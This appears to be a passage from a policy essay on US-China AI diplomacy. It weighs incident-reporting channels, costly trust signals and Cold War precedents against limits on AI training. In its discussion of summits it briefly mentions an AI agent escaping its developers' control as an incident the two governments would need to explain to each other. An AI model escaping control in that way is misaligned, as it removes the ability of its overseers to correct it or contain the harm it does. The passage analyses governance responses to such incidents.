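How much confidence a small step builds depends on whether an untrustworthy government would have taken it too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing would keep to a limit. Beijing then reports an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies. If a government that keeps its word would report it 90 percent of the time, and one that does not would report it 30 percent of the time, Washington should now think the chance is:

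(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 67 percent

In the assurance game, this would take Washington past the 50 percent threshold above which being careful is the better choice. But if the report is so harmless that an untrustworthy government would send it 80 percent of the time, the chance that Beijing is trustworthy rises only to 43 percent. If Beijing keeps quiet about the accident and American spies discover it, the chance falls to 9 percent, so an incident channel can also damage trust.

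Nearly everything the two governments have done together so far is something an untrustworthy government would also do. They have met, exchanged views, agreed that people should control nuclear weapons, and signed declarations that impose no duties. If either government reported a real accident or showed the other how it tests unreleased models, that would be better evidence of trustworthiness, because it would be giving something up.

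The Cold War shows that steps such as hotlines can come before limits on weapons, but it is less clear that they cause those limits. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, the year of the first test ban. Both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders enough to make them want an agreement. A serious AI accident might also make rival governments want one, if it left them able to respond.

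Summits and hotlines are not taking the place of a limit on training, because neither Trump nor Xi was about to accept one. Cancelling the talks would not bring a limit closer, and would leave the two governments with no agreed way to explain an escaped agent to each other. There are still reasons to worry that talks will substitute for limits. The thresholds promised in Seoul disappeared, and the New Delhi declaration won almost universal support because it required very little. Trump could also point to the new dialogue when critics ask what he is doing about the danger.

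The risk of substitution is greater inside each country, where politicians may treat the incident channel as a reason to put off domestic laws. Without waiting for Beijing, Congress could require American developers to report serious incidents quickly, and China could extend its rules for public chatbots to models that companies use internally. Both changes would make the channel work better. Without them, it will have no reliable information to carry.

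On the present record, the United States and China could plausibly agree in 2027 to notify each other of some accidents and to use shared testing methods. They are unlikely to agree to a verified limit on training while Trump opposes global rules and China regards a slowdown as a way to keep it behind. Another declaration that humans must stay in control would add very little support for the hopeful view. That view will have some evidence behind it if, by the time leaders meet in Manchester, the two governments have agreed on which incidents require notice, named the staff who will respond, and exchanged a warning about a real incident.
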